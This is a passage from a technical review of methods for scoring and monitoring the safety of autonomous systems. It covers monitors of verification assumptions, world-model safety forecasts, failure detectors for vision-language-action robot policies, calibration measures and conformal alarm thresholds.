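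Both scores have worked as intended in simulated deliveries. Israelsen and Ahmed report that Israelsen also tested them on 255 paid online participants. Each participant decided whether to send the truck on each of 40 delivery tasks. Those who received one or both scores earned considerably more points than those who received neither. Their stated trust in the truck rose less, and they took about as long to decide.

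The study shows that people can use such scores when the scores are good, but not what happens to the scores when the model of the task is wrong. If the real gang is faster than the simulated one, every simulated delivery contains the same mistake, and outcome assessment can stay high while the danger grows. The model quality factor should detect this error, but it still has no implementation. The same limitation would apply to a neural network controller. A designer could run it in a simulator and apply the outcome formula unchanged, but the score would be no more accurate than the simulator.

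### Confidence that a safety proof applies

A safety proof also depends on a model, but its assumptions are explicit, so software can check them during a run. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) prove that the system is safe under stated assumptions, build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds, and combine the monitors' outputs into one number.

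The first test system was the mountain car, a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill. It has to back up the opposite slope first to gather speed, and a run counts as safe if the car reaches the top within 110 steps. Verification software calculated every path that the car and its neural network controller could take from a given range of starting conditions. The proof assumes that the starting position and sensor errors lie in the region where the calculation succeeded, and that the car moves as the model predicts, on the less steep of two possible hills.

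The monitor for the first assumption begins with many guesses about the starting position and sensor errors. It gives more weight to guesses that fit the observations and reports how much weight lies in the proven region. The other monitor tests whether the last six observations are consistent with the model.

If the monitors report 0.95 and 0.90, the product rule gives

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

This product is exactly right if the assumptions hold or fail independently and both monitors are perfectly calibrated. Dependence makes little difference here, because the chance that both assumptions hold must be between 0.85 and 0.90 however they are related. It matters more at low values. Two readings of 0.6 give a product of 0.36, but the true chance could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60.

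If the monitors are accurate, the product underestimates the chance that both assumptions hold when they tend to fail together, and overestimates it when they tend to fail on different occasions. Underestimating is the safer error. Ruchkin and colleagues instead regard independence as conservative unless the two assumptions can fail for the same reason. A shared cause is still dangerous if it misleads both monitors, because then the 0.95 and the 0.90 are both wrong.

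Ruchkin and colleagues also derive a limit on the average calibration error of the product when the monitors are imperfect. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the monitors' largest calibration errors and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of their readings, then under several independence conditions the limit is usually

*s*₁*s*₂ + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, the theoretical limit on the product's error is about 0.14. On the mountain car, the monitors' largest errors were 0.16 and 0.32, which puts the limit above 0.5, but the product's measured error was only 0.09.

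A value of 0.855 is the confidence that the proof applies, but a run can end safely even when the proof doesn't apply. On the mountain car, 18 percent of runs that broke an assumption still ended safely. If every run that satisfies the assumptions is safe, the chance of a safe ending is 0.855 + 0.145 × 0.18, or about 0.88. The score is most useful when few runs that break an assumption end safely, because otherwise it raises alarms on runs that would have gone well.

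The second test system was a simulated underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. It had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. In about a third of the runs, a fin jammed, which limited how sharply the vehicle could turn. Only 6 percent of the cases that broke an assumption ended safely. The table shows how well each score predicted safety itself. "Ranking" is how often a random safe case scored higher than a random unsafe one; guessing would give 50 percent.

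| Score | Car: ranking | Car: average calibration error | Vehicle: ranking | Vehicle: average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the state alone | 69.9% | 0.285 | 79.6% | 0.111 |
| Monitor of the model alone | 67.4% | 0.241 | 65.9% | 0.239 |
| Product | 78.4% | 0.129 | 82.1% | 0.107 |
| Weighted average | 74.2% | 0.223 | 80.7% | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 0.129 | 82.9% | 0.079 |
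| Bayesian update | 76.0% | 0.328 | 91.7% | 0.140 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped on the mountain car. On the underwater vehicle, multiplying their readings was barely better than using the state monitor alone, and those results come from 194 runs, compared with 2,002 for the car. Averaging the readings does worse than multiplying them because a high reading from one monitor can offset a low one from the other, although the proof depends on both assumptions.

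The last two methods in the table learn how to combine the readings from runs labeled with whether the assumptions held. These labels don't guarantee a better score, since the Bayesian method was the best at ranking on the vehicle but the worst calibrated on the car. The averages also obscure some overconfidence. In its worst range of readings, the product was about 0.18 too high on both systems. Ruchkin and colleagues call this largest overestimate the conservative calibration error.

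### Forecasting what the camera will see

A proof of this kind needs equations for how the system moves and how its sensors respond. Nobody has such equations for a camera pointed at an ordinary road. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) instead predict safety from recent images and the controller's commands.

Two designs have been compared. A direct predictor is a network that uses recent images to predict whether the situation will be safe or unsafe a chosen number of frames ahead. The other design uses a world model, a network that has learned how the scene changes. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a forecaster predicts the compressed images for future frames, and an evaluator judges whether they show a safe situation. The argument for using separate networks is that each has an easier task than a single network that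 must learn both how the scene moves and what counts as safe.

The tests used three systems:

- a simulated racing car, which is safe while it is on the track
- a simulated cart that balances a pole, which is safe while the pole leans no more than 6 degrees
- the Donkey Car, a small physical car with a camera, which is safe while it stays in the right-hand lane

Each pair in the table gives the best result from four direct predictors, then the best from four predictors with a world model. Choosing the best after the test makes both designs look better than they are. The F1 score combines the share of "safe" predictions that are correct with the share of safe situations that are predicted safe, and 100 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), measured after calibration, and lower is better.

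| System | Frames ahead | F1 score | Unsafe cases judged safe | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.0 / 94.6 | 25% / 17% | 0.002 / 0.060 |
| Racing car | 120 | 80.9 / 89.4 | 35% / 24% | 0.052 / 0.056 |
| Racing car | 180 | 75.1 / 79.0 | 43% / 34% | 0.094 / 0.052 |
| Cart pole | 10 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 5% / 3% | 0.001 / 0.028 |
| Cart pole | 20 | 94.5 / 99.1 | 22% / 17% | 0.014 / 0.021 |
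| Cart pole | 30 | 95.2 / 95.2 | 34% / 28% | 0.038 / 0.077 |
| Donkey Car | 30 | 89.0 / 88.2 | 25% / 29% | 0.004 / 0.022 |
| Donkey Car | 60 | 83.7 / 83.7 | 31% / 27% | 0.019 / 0.062 |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 77.2 / 77.2 | 39% / 37% | 0.073 / 0.079 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that world models do better than direct predictors, especially over long horizons. World models do lead on the racing car, but their lead in F1 score is smallest at the longest horizon. On the Donkey Car, the only physical system, the best world model ties with the best direct predictor at 60 and 90 frames and is slightly worse at 30. Four of the nine F1 comparisons are ties to two decimal places, which is surprising for networks trained separately, so someone should check those figures before relying on them.

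Direct predictors usually gave better probabilities, with better Brier scores in eight of the nine comparisons, but world models were better at avoiding the most dangerous mistake, judging an unsafe case safe. A designer who wants an alarm might therefore choose a different method from one who wants to weigh the chance of failure against the drawbacks of interrupting the task.

At the longest horizons, even the best predictors labeled between 28 and 43 percent of unsafe cases as safe. Calibration can't add the missing information, but it brings the predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. At 90 frames on the Donkey Car, it reduced one direct predictor's average calibration error from 0.28 to 0.07, and one world model's from 0.24 to 0.03. Mao and colleagues therefore recommend predicting a probability of safety instead of a yes-or-no label. They also give each probability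 an error margin, which averages 0.09 for the racing car, 0.04 for the cart pole and 0.06 for the Donkey Car. The margin applies to the average over a group of similar predictions, so an individual prediction may be further off.

Forecast images are distorted, so an evaluator trained on real images is less accurate on them. On the racing car, the evaluator's F1 score fell from 99.6 on real images to 63.9 on badly distorted forecasts, and it labeled 53 percent of the unsafe forecasts as safe. Mao and colleagues reduced this share to 7 percent by adjusting the evaluator for each image. The software makes several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, then slightly changes the evaluator's weights so that its predictions for the copies agree and become more certain. The gain was smaller on the other systems. If the evaluator's first prediction is wrong,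 the adjustment can make it more certain of the wrong answer.

These predictors estimate whether the system will be safe at one future frame. A car could leave the track at frame 40 and be back on it at frame 60, and the label for frame 60 would be "safe". Estimating the chance that a whole run ends without an accident requires a label that covers every frame up to the end. The method also works only for dangers visible on camera, so it couldn't warn of a crack inside an aircraft's wing.

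### Learning from labelled failures

Robot arms that follow written instructions face too many tasks for anyone to define safety for each one. It is easier to record whole runs and label each as a success or a failure. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for vision-language-action policies that learns from such labels. Its input is the policy's internal features, which are the numbers in the last layer before they are turned into movements. When a policy called π₀-FAST was failing, these features gathered in the same region whatever the task, so a detector might recognise failure on a task it has never seen.

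The detector is a small network with one or two layers. One version gives each moment a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values over the run:

score at time *t* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v_t*

Training raises the score on failed runs and lowers it on successful ones. Another version uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier moments, to output a single value between 0 and 1. Both versions take less than a millisecond per step.

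The simulated tests covered three policies (OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST) on ten long household tasks, three of which were kept out of the detector's training, and a version of π₀ on a second set of tasks. On tasks left out of training, the adding version ranked a random failure above a random success 78.0 percent of the time on average, and the recurrent version did so 77.0 percent of the time. The best alternative that worked with every policy measured whether the features were closer to those of past failures or past successes, and it reached 73.9 percent. Scores based on the probabilities of the policy's own outputs reached at most 61.6 percent.

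*SAFE*'s advantage varied across tasks and models. On the second set of tasks, it reached 84.8 percent, about ten points more than the best alternative, and with OpenVLA it led by four points. With π₀ and π₀-FAST on the household tasks, scores based on repeated samples of the policy's actions did slightly better, but drawing ten samples made π₀ about 1.5 times slower and π₀-FAST about 2.2 times slower. *SAFE* also did best on a real robot arm, in a test of 13 tasks with 60 runs each.

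Römer and colleagues found a drawback to adding up values in a different detector. Failed runs often last longer than successful ones, so a score that accumulates over the whole run can separate them partly by length, and only late in the run. Length is probably not the main reason for the result in *SAFE*, because the recurrent version doesn't accumulate values and did almost as well.

### Predicting failure without examples of it

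Crashing a robot on purpose to collect failure data is expensive and sometimes dangerous. FIPER, the method from Römer and colleagues' 2025 paper, needs data only from successful runs. It raises an alarm when unfamiliar observations and scattered actions persist together.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation. Engineers create one network with random weights and never train it. They train a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs are similar on observations like those and different on unfamiliar ones, so the size of the difference is the score. FIPER applies this method to the policy's compressed version of the camera images, which reduces alarms about visual details that don't matter to the task.

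Römer and colleagues compared FIPER with four existing detectors, including logpZO and STAC, on three simulated tasks and two real ones. In the table, accuracy means balanced accuracy, which gives failures and successes equal weight. Alarm time is when the alarm went off, averaged over the failed runs that the detector caught and given as a percentage of the longest run allowed.

| Task | FIPER: accuracy | FIPER: alarm time | Most accurate existing detector | Its accuracy | Its alarm time |
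|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 66% | 32% | logpZO | 67% | 48% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 73% | 28% | PCA-kmeans | 75% | 19% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 71% | 32% | STAC | 71% | 52% |
| Folding a rope (real) | 85% | 33% | STAC | 67% | 44% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 96% | 27% | logpZO | 92% | 26% |

FIPER's average accuracy was 78 percent, compared with 69 percent for logpZO, the best existing detector overall. Most of that lead comes from the tasks with the rope and the T-shaped block. On each simulated task, at least one existing detector matched or slightly exceeded FIPER's accuracy, but it was a different detector each time, so a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

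Waiting for both signals delays the alarm. The two together raised it at 30 percent of the maximum length, compared with 18 percent for the unfamiliarity score alone and 25 percent for the action score alone. Where a failure could injure someone, Römer and colleagues suggest raising the alarm on either signal and accepting more false alarms.

An alarm at 30 percent of the task's maximum length is too late to prevent a failure if the robot had already dropped the block at 20 percent. To measure the time available to act, someone has to record when each failure began.

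### Labelling the moment of failure

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through 1,500 simulated runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task and, if it recovered, when it did so. These labels address a weakness in *SAFE*'s training, which uses only one label for each run. If a robot works normally for 60 steps and then drops a pot, *SAFE* treats all 60 normal steps as examples of failure.

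Labelling every frame is slow, so FailureSpot has a person label only 15 percent of the runs. To choose them, it first trains a detector on automatic signals from the policy's actions, such as plans that contradict the previous plan or unusually large movements, and then selects the runs on which this detector is least certain. With π₀, a detector trained only on the automatic signals ranked failed runs above successful ones just 30 percent of the time on new tasks, which is much worse than guessing. Ma and colleagues observed that π₀ often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, and a robot that does this produces consistent plans and ordinary movements.

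With the human labels added, FailureSpot reached 82 percent with π₀ on new tasks, compared with 68 percent for *SAFE*. It distinguished failing moments from normal ones 90 percent of the time, versus 77 percent for *SAFE*. With π₀-FAST, it beat logpZO by less than two points on whole runs. With OpenVLA, it did no better than *SAFE* on new tasks by either measure.

At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's average alarm time was earlier than the average time at which failures began. This is better evidence of early warning than a percentage of the maximum run length. But many individual alarms could still be late, and an alarm long before anything has gone wrong may be a false alarm on a run that later failed. A more useful measure would be the share of failures in which the alarm came early enough for the fallback to act.

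Ma and colleagues describe two other recent approaches. Foresight uses the internal features of a world model to look for failures, combining the idea behind *SAFE* with the forecasting described above. Hide-and-Seek tries to locate the failing part of a run by comparing runs, without frame-by-frame labels.

### Do detectors learn only the failures they were shown?

A detector trained on failures may recognise only the kinds in its training set. If every failed run in that set involves a missed grasp, the detector may not recognise a frozen arm as a failure.

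In *SAFE*, the adding version scored 81.4 percent on tasks in its training set and 78.0 percent on new ones. The method that measured distance to past failures and successes fell further, from 81.3 to 73.9 percent, so the trained network seems to have learned something more general than a list of bad situations.

Ma and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They retrained *SAFE* using the same ten household tasks, but trained it on three and tested it on seven, whereas the original experiments trained it on seven and tested it on three. The table shows how often each detector ranked a failed run above a successful one on new tasks. Where there are two figures, the first is for the simple network and the second for the recurrent one.

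| Policy | *SAFE*, original test (seven training tasks) | *SAFE*, repeated by Ma and colleagues (three training tasks) | FailureSpot (three training tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 73% / 71% | 68% / 63% | 82% / 79% |
| π₀-FAST | 80% / 84% | 70% / 73% | 83% / 78% |
| OpenVLA | 73% / 72% | 55% / 57% | 50% / 56% |

Every *SAFE* figure is lower with fewer training tasks. The two sets of experiments used different runs and may have differed in other ways, so the number of tasks may not explain the whole drop. Still, the pattern matches the objection's prediction that a detector trained on failures from fewer tasks does worse on new ones.

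OpenVLA's results are the hardest to explain. Every detector in Ma and colleagues' main comparison scored below 60 percent on OpenVLA's new tasks, including logpZO and ActProbe, which uses only the policy's actions. A shortage of failures probably isn't the reason, since OpenVLA failed on 46 percent of its runs, compared with only 19 percent for π₀. OpenVLA plans one movement at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare, but that affects only some of the detectors. A detector that works on one policy may not work on another.

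Both sets of experiments held out tasks, but a new task can still produce a familiar failure. A missed grasp looks much the same whether the robot was reaching for a pot or a book. Ma and colleagues also found that each policy tends to fail in its own way, with π₀ repeating failed grasps, π₀-FAST swinging its arm about and OpenVLA ceasing to move. A more direct test of the objection would hold out a type of failure, for instance by training a detector on missed grasps and testing it on arms that stop moving.

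FIPER and the velocity-field disagreement between two policies avoid the objection because neither uses examples of failure. But a detector built only from successful runs can flag a harmless change as the start of a failure, and FIPER raised false alarms on about a third of successful runs. Römer and colleagues tested it only on policies that perform a single task, whereas a policy that accepts new instructions will constantly meet unfamiliar situations. A developer could run both kinds of detector, since each may catch failures that the other misses, but responding to an alarm from either would combine their false alarms.

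## Calibrating the score and setting an alarm threshold

Before a score can trigger a fallback, the designer has to choose which values should raise an alarm. To read the score as a probability as well, the designer has to check it against recorded outcomes. Both tasks need rollouts with known outcomes, and the results apply only to later runs that resemble those rollouts.

### Measuring calibration

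Let *f_i* be the score on case *i*, between 0 and 1, and let *y_i* be 1 if the run ended safely and 0 if it did not. Over *N* cases,

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ_i (*f_i* − *y_i*)²

A perfect forecaster would score 0. Always answering 0.5 gives 0.25, so a score above 0.25 is worse than no information at all.

Three other measures sort the cases into bins with similar scores. If bin *k* holds *n_k* cases with an average score of *f̄_k*, and a share *ȳ_k* of them ended safely, then

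expected calibration error = Σ_k (*n_k*/*N*) × |*f̄_k* − *ȳ_k*|

maximum calibration error = the largest |*f̄_k* − *ȳ_k*|

conservative calibration error = the largest (*f̄_k* − *ȳ_k*)

Ruchkin and colleagues introduced the last of these for safety-critical systems. It measures only overconfidence, because a score that is too high leaves a failing controller running, which is worse than the false alarms caused by a score that is too low. A value of zero or less means that no bin is overconfident.

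Suppose a robot completes 200 rollouts with these scores:

| Average score in bin | Rollouts | Ended safely | Observed frequency | Score minus frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 68 | 0.85 | +0.10 |

The expected calibration error is (20 × 0.20 + 40 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.05 + 80 × 0.10) / 200, or 0.085. The maximum error is 0.20 and comes from the lowest scores, which are too pessimistic. The conservative error is 0.10 and comes from the top scores. It matters more for safety because 12 of the 80 runs with top scores failed, compared with the 4 expected from their scores.

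The choice of measure can change which score looks better. On the mountain car, the product rule and logistic regression both had an expected calibration error of 0.129 for predicting safety, but their conservative errors were 0.18 and −0.02, respectively. Almost all of logistic regression's error was therefore excess caution.

In the table, 149 of the 200 runs ended safely. A score that always reads 0.745 would therefore have a calibration error of zero but, like the display that always reads 0.9, would be useless for switching. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use a standard split of the Brier score that exposes this problem:

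Brier score = average of (*f* − η)² + average of η(1 − η)

Here η is the frequency of safe endings among cases that receive the score *f*. The first term measures miscalibration. The second is small only if the score separates safe runs from unsafe ones. If we give every run in a bin the bin's average score, the robot's score in the table comes to 0.009 + 0.178 = 0.187, and the constant score comes to 0 + 0.190. Before recalibration, the robot's score is barely better than the constant. Recalibration can remove the 0.009 but not the 0.178.

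The same algebra can be used to check published figures, because a Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the expected calibration error on the same cases. For one direct predictor on the Donkey Car at a horizon of 30 frames, Mao and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.13 and a Brier score of 0.004, but 0.13² is about 0.017. Either one figure is wrong or they come from different cases. Without that predictor, the Brier scores of the direct predictors and the world models both average about 0.062 at that horizon. The best remaining direct predictor still beats the best world model, with a score of 0.010 against 0.022.

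Small bins make all the binned measures noisy. If the true frequency in a bin of 20 runs is 0.5, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.11, so part of the largest gap in the table could be chance. With 194 runs of the underwater vehicle, the product's maximum calibration error averaged 0.34 over 20 random splits of the data and varied by about 0.18 between splits.

A report of calibration error also needs to state which event the score is predicting. The mountain car's state monitor had a calibration error of 0.021 for predicting whether the assumption it was built to check was true, but 0.285 for predicting whether the car reached the top in time.

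### Fitting a curve to the scores

Recalibration leaves the network alone and replaces each raw score with a corrected one. Platt scaling converts a score *m* into its log-odds, ln(*m*/(1 − *m*)), and fits two numbers, *c* and *d*, to recorded outcomes:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(*c* × log-odds + *d*))

Setting *c* = −1 and *d* = 0 leaves the scores unchanged. For the 200 rollouts above, *c* = −0.5 and *d* = −0.25 turn the four scores into 0.46, 0.61, 0.72 and 0.85, which reduces the expected calibration error from 0.085 to 0.022.

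Ruchkin and colleagues add a weight λ that penalizes overconfidence more heavily during the fit. Setting λ = 0.5 gives the ordinary method. With λ = 0.8, the best-fitting score for a group of runs that end safely 90 percent of the time is 0.69. This makes the stated probability less accurate but adds a margin of safety.

Squaring a score is a cruder way to make it cautious. On the underwater vehicle, squaring the product of the two monitors lowered its conservative error from 0.18 to −0.04, raised its expected error from 0.11 to 0.24, and left its ranking unchanged. On the mountain car, squaring raised the expected error by a similar amount but hardly reduced the overconfidence, so a designer has to check the effect on each system.

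Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the raw score rises. If 100 runs with scores near 0.6 ended safely 70 percent of the time, and 100 runs with scores near 0.7 did so 60 percent of the time, the method gives both groups 0.65. This creates ties, so the new score may distinguish fewer cases than the old one. The method also needs more data than Platt scaling. Each step of the curve is an observed frequency, with a standard error of up to 0.10 for 25 independent runs and up to 0.025 for 400. Platt scaling estimates its two numbers from all the runs at once but can't fit unusually shaped curves.

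Mao and colleagues tried seven recalibration methods. Isotonic regression worked best on the racing car, and an ensemble of closely related curves worked best on the cart pole and the Donkey Car. They had 60,000 calibration examples for the racing car and 90,000 for the cart pole. For the Donkey Car, people spent five to ten hours labelling more than 10,000 images.

Results varied a lot. One direct predictor's calibration error fell from 0.139 to 0.009 on the racing car at 180 frames, while another's fell only from 0.210 to 0.197 on the Donkey Car at 60 frames. Mao and colleagues treat their examples as independent, but a small physical car is unlikely to have made thousands of separate runs. Neighbouring frames from one run contain much the same information, so the effective sample size was probably far smaller than the number of images.

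### A threshold with a bounded false alarm rate

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without turning the score into a probability or using examples of failure. For a score that rises when something is wrong, split conformal prediction works as follows.

1. Collect *N* successful rollouts that played no part in training the score.
2. Record the highest score in each rollout.
3. Choose a false alarm rate α and calculate *k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
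4. Use the *k*th smallest of the recorded values as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new run exceeds it.

With 99 rollouts and α = 5 percent, *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. Five of those places are above the 95th value, so the chance of a false alarm at any time during the run is at most 5 percent. This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with any of the old ones wouldn't change the probabilities. The bound holds even if the scores aren't normally distributed or the score is poorly designed.

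Lee and Har apply this rule to 50 successful simulated rollouts per group of tasks, where the threshold is the 49th smallest value, and to 20 on their real robot, where it is the largest value. With fewer than 19 rollouts, *k* exceeds *N*, so the rule gives no finite threshold at the 5 percent level. With ten, the lowest rate it can guarantee is one in 11, or about 9 percent. Römer and colleagues had only ten successful rollouts for each of their real tasks, but averaged their results over nominal rates from 1 to 10 percent, most of which are lower than ten rollouts can guarantee.

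In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) describe a detector that tracks the objects around a robot and compares their movements with expert demonstrations. They calculate the quantile without the "+ 1" in the formula, so they call their error level approximate. With 20 rollouts and a constant threshold, leaving out the "+ 1" would mean taking the 19th value instead of the 20th, and the false alarm rate would be about 9.5 percent instead of 5.

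Choosing a threshold without seeing any failures made detection modestly worse in their tests. They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. With conformal thresholds, the better of their two scores reached 0.68 and 0.64 on two datasets, compared with 0.75 and 0.72 with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight.

The 5 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. For any one set of 99 rollouts, the long-run false alarm rate will usually be between 2 and 9 percent, depending on which runs it contains.

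This guarantee does not limit the number of missed failures. A random score also satisfies it, with alarms on 5 percent of successful runs and 5 percent of failed ones. A designer who has recorded failures can use them to set the threshold instead. With 19 failed rollouts, an alarm set at the lowest of their 19 peak scores would miss at most one new failure in 20, provided that new failures resemble the recorded ones. That threshold may be so low that the alarm also stops most successful runs.

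The conformal level is also not the probability that an alarm is right. *SAFE* describes a run that crosses the threshold as a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α, which is easy to misread that way. Suppose 200 runs in 10,000 fail, and the alarm catches 60 percent of failures and goes off on 5 percent of successes. That gives 120 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only about one alarm in five is right.

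### A threshold that changes during the run

A robot's score often rises during a difficult step, such as a grasp, even when all is well. A constant threshold has to be high enough for the grasp, which makes it insensitive at other times. Setting a separate threshold for each moment, at the 95th percentile of scores from successful runs, avoids this problem but gives each run many chances to raise a false alarm. With 20 independent moments, 64 percent of successful runs would raise at least one. Real scores change gradually, so the actual rate would be lower, but it would no longer be guaranteed to stay within 5 percent.

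Functional conformal prediction keeps the guarantee by treating each run's whole score curve as one observation. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed the version that several robot failure detectors use. In outline, the designer splits the successful runs in two. The first half gives the average score at each moment and a measure of its usual spread. For each run in the second half, the designer finds the greatest number of spreads by which the score ever rose above the average, and applies the conformal rule to those numbers. If the result is 2.5, then

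threshold at time *t* = average at *t* + 2.5 × spread at *t*

Suppose the score averages 1 with a spread of 0.5 at the start, and 4 with a spread of 1 during the grasp. The threshold is 2.25 at the start and 6.5 during the grasp. A score of 3 in the first second raises an alarm, but it would not if the threshold were 6.5 throughout.

Römer and colleagues compared all three kinds of threshold in FIPER, their detector that waits for both unfamiliar observations and scattered actions:

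| Threshold | Bounds false alarms? | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm | Average alarm time (share of maximum length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Functional band | Yes | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Separate percentile at each moment | No | 91% | 65% | 30% |

The band caught many more failures than the constant threshold but also raised a few more false alarms. The nominal false alarm rate averaged 5.5 percent, but the two bounded methods raised alarms on 16 and 13 percent of successful runs. Some of these runs took place in deliberately altered conditions that the bound doesn't cover, so the higher rates don't contradict the theory.

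If a robot works more slowly than usual, a changing threshold may come back down before the robot reaches the grasp. Lee and Har chose a constant threshold because altered conditions can change a robot's speed, so that the timing of its runs no longer matches the calibration runs.

### What breaks the guarantee in operation

Distribution shift is the most obvious cause. Lee and Har calibrated their thresholds on standard tasks and applied them unchanged to 12 groups of altered tasks. With their perturbation score, the alarm went off in at least 40 percent of failed runs and stayed off in at least 40 percent of successful runs in every group. With PCA-kmeans, which measures distance from the features of successful runs, it fell below 40 percent on at least one of these measures in ten groups.

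In one group with altered surroundings, PCA-kmeans still ranked a failure above a success 95 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy at the old threshold was only 68 percent. With ranking that good, some other constant threshold would have reached at least 84 percent, so recalibrating on a few runs from the new surroundings might have recovered much of the loss.

Error margins around a probability don't necessarily widen under shift either. Mao and colleagues group their validation cases by score, draw many random samples from each group, and give each group a margin that covers the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in 95 percent of samples. On test data from the same source, the margins covered the gap 96 to 99 percent of the time. Each margin is fixed for its range of scores, so a network that stays confident in fog will keep its narrow margin. The wider margins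 that Mao and colleagues expect in unfamiliar conditions will appear only if the score moves into a range with a wider margin.

Acting on the alarm also changes the data available for later calibration. Suppose engineers recalibrate every month on runs that finished without an alarm. Each month the 5 percent of successful runs with the highest scores are missing from the new calibration set, so the next threshold is lower. After ten thresholds, only 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent, of successful runs would finish without an alarm, although the engineers set the false-alarm rate at 5 percent each time. To prevent this, they need some runs with the fallback switched off. A new version of the controller also needs a new calibration set, because its scores and its route through the task may both differ. An adapting network can change in these ways during a flight.

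Repeated use of one calibration set also weakens the guarantee, but this is harder to notice. An engineer who tries 20 versions of a score on the same 99 rollouts and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms has partly selected for luck. Römer and colleagues used the same successful runs to train FIPER's unfamiliarity score and to set its threshold, and acknowledge that their bound strictly requires separate sets. Such a score is usually lower on the runs used to train it than on new ones, so a threshold set on those runs tends to be too low. Running several monitors can also increase false alarms. If any of ten monitors can raise the alarm and each has a 5 percent false alarm rate, the combined rate could be as high as 50 percent.

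Rare failures are also a problem for calibration. If one run in 1,000 fails, 10,000 recorded runs contain about ten failures, too few to fit the curve in the range that matters. A bin of 200 runs without a failure is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent. Average measures don't help, because a constant score of 0.999, which cannot distinguish failures from successes, still gets a near-perfect Brier score of 0.001.

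Averages can also hide poor performance in a subgroup. Suppose a delivery robot does 90 percent of its runs by day and 10 percent at night. If the false alarm rate is 1.1 percent by day and 40 percent at night, the overall rate is 5 percent and the guarantee holds. A calibrated probability can hide the same problem. Among runs with a score of 0.9, 97.5 percent might end safely on dry floors and only 60 percent on wet ones. If one in five of these runs is on a wet floor, 90 percent end safely overall, so the score is perfectly calibrated. A designer who knows the groups in advance can calibrate each separately, but each group then needs at least 19 successful runs for a 5 percent threshold, and far more for a fitted curve.

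### Adjusting the error level as results arrive

Adaptive conformal prediction responds to shift by correcting itself after every result. Mao and colleagues note that motion planners have used it to avoid collisions among several moving agents. Suppose a planner draws a circle around the place where it expects a pedestrian to be one second later, and wants the pedestrian to be outside the circle only 5 percent of the time. The planner keeps a working error level α_t, uses it to set the size of the circle, and updates it each second:

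new α_t = α_t + γ × (0.05 − miss)

The miss is 1 if the pedestrian was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the working level adjusts. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level from 0.05 to 0.0025, which makes the next circle much larger. Each success then raises the level by 0.0025, so it takes 19 successes to return to 0.05.

This rule bounds the long-run miss rate without exchangeability. The working level can't drift far below 0, where the circle becomes unlimited, or far above 1, where it vanishes, because the next update pushes the level back. The adjustments after misses and after successes must therefore roughly cancel over time. If the level starts at 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the average miss rate over 1,000 updates will be within 2 percentage points of the target, however the pedestrians behave.

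However, the guarantee covers only the average miss rate. A system could meet it with no misses in ordinary conditions and 50 consecutive misses in an emergency. The rule also depends on prompt feedback. Sensors can measure a pedestrian's position a second later, but once the fallback has taken over, it is often impossible to know whether the task would have failed. Adaptive methods therefore work better for error bars on things that sensors soon measure, such as an aircraft's next rotation rate, than for alarms about how a task will end.

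### Temporal-difference calibration

A competence score has to be calibrated throughout a run, although the outcome arrives only at the end. The usual training method gives every moment the final label. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead train each prediction to match the next one, and only the last to match the outcome:

loss = Σ_t (*f_t* − *f*_{t+1})² + (*f_T* − *y*)²

The target *f*_{t+1} comes from an older copy of the network, so training moves the earlier prediction towards the later one and not the reverse. Over many runs, information about the outcome spreads back to the earliest predictions. Reinforcement learning has long used this method, called temporal-difference learning, to estimate how much reward a policy will collect. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that the prediction with the lowest Brier score at any moment is the expected outcome given everything so far. For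 a task that either succeeds or fails, this is the same quantity as the expected reward.

For example, suppose one run begins from an unusual position, reaches an ordinary grasp and then fails, although 18 of 20 runs that reached the same grasp succeeded. The usual method pushes the prediction for the unusual start towards 0 because it uses only the result of that one run. The temporal-difference method pushes it towards 0.9 because it uses the results of all 20. This is an improvement if the failure was bad luck, but a mistake if the starting position caused the failure in a way that the later inputs don't show.

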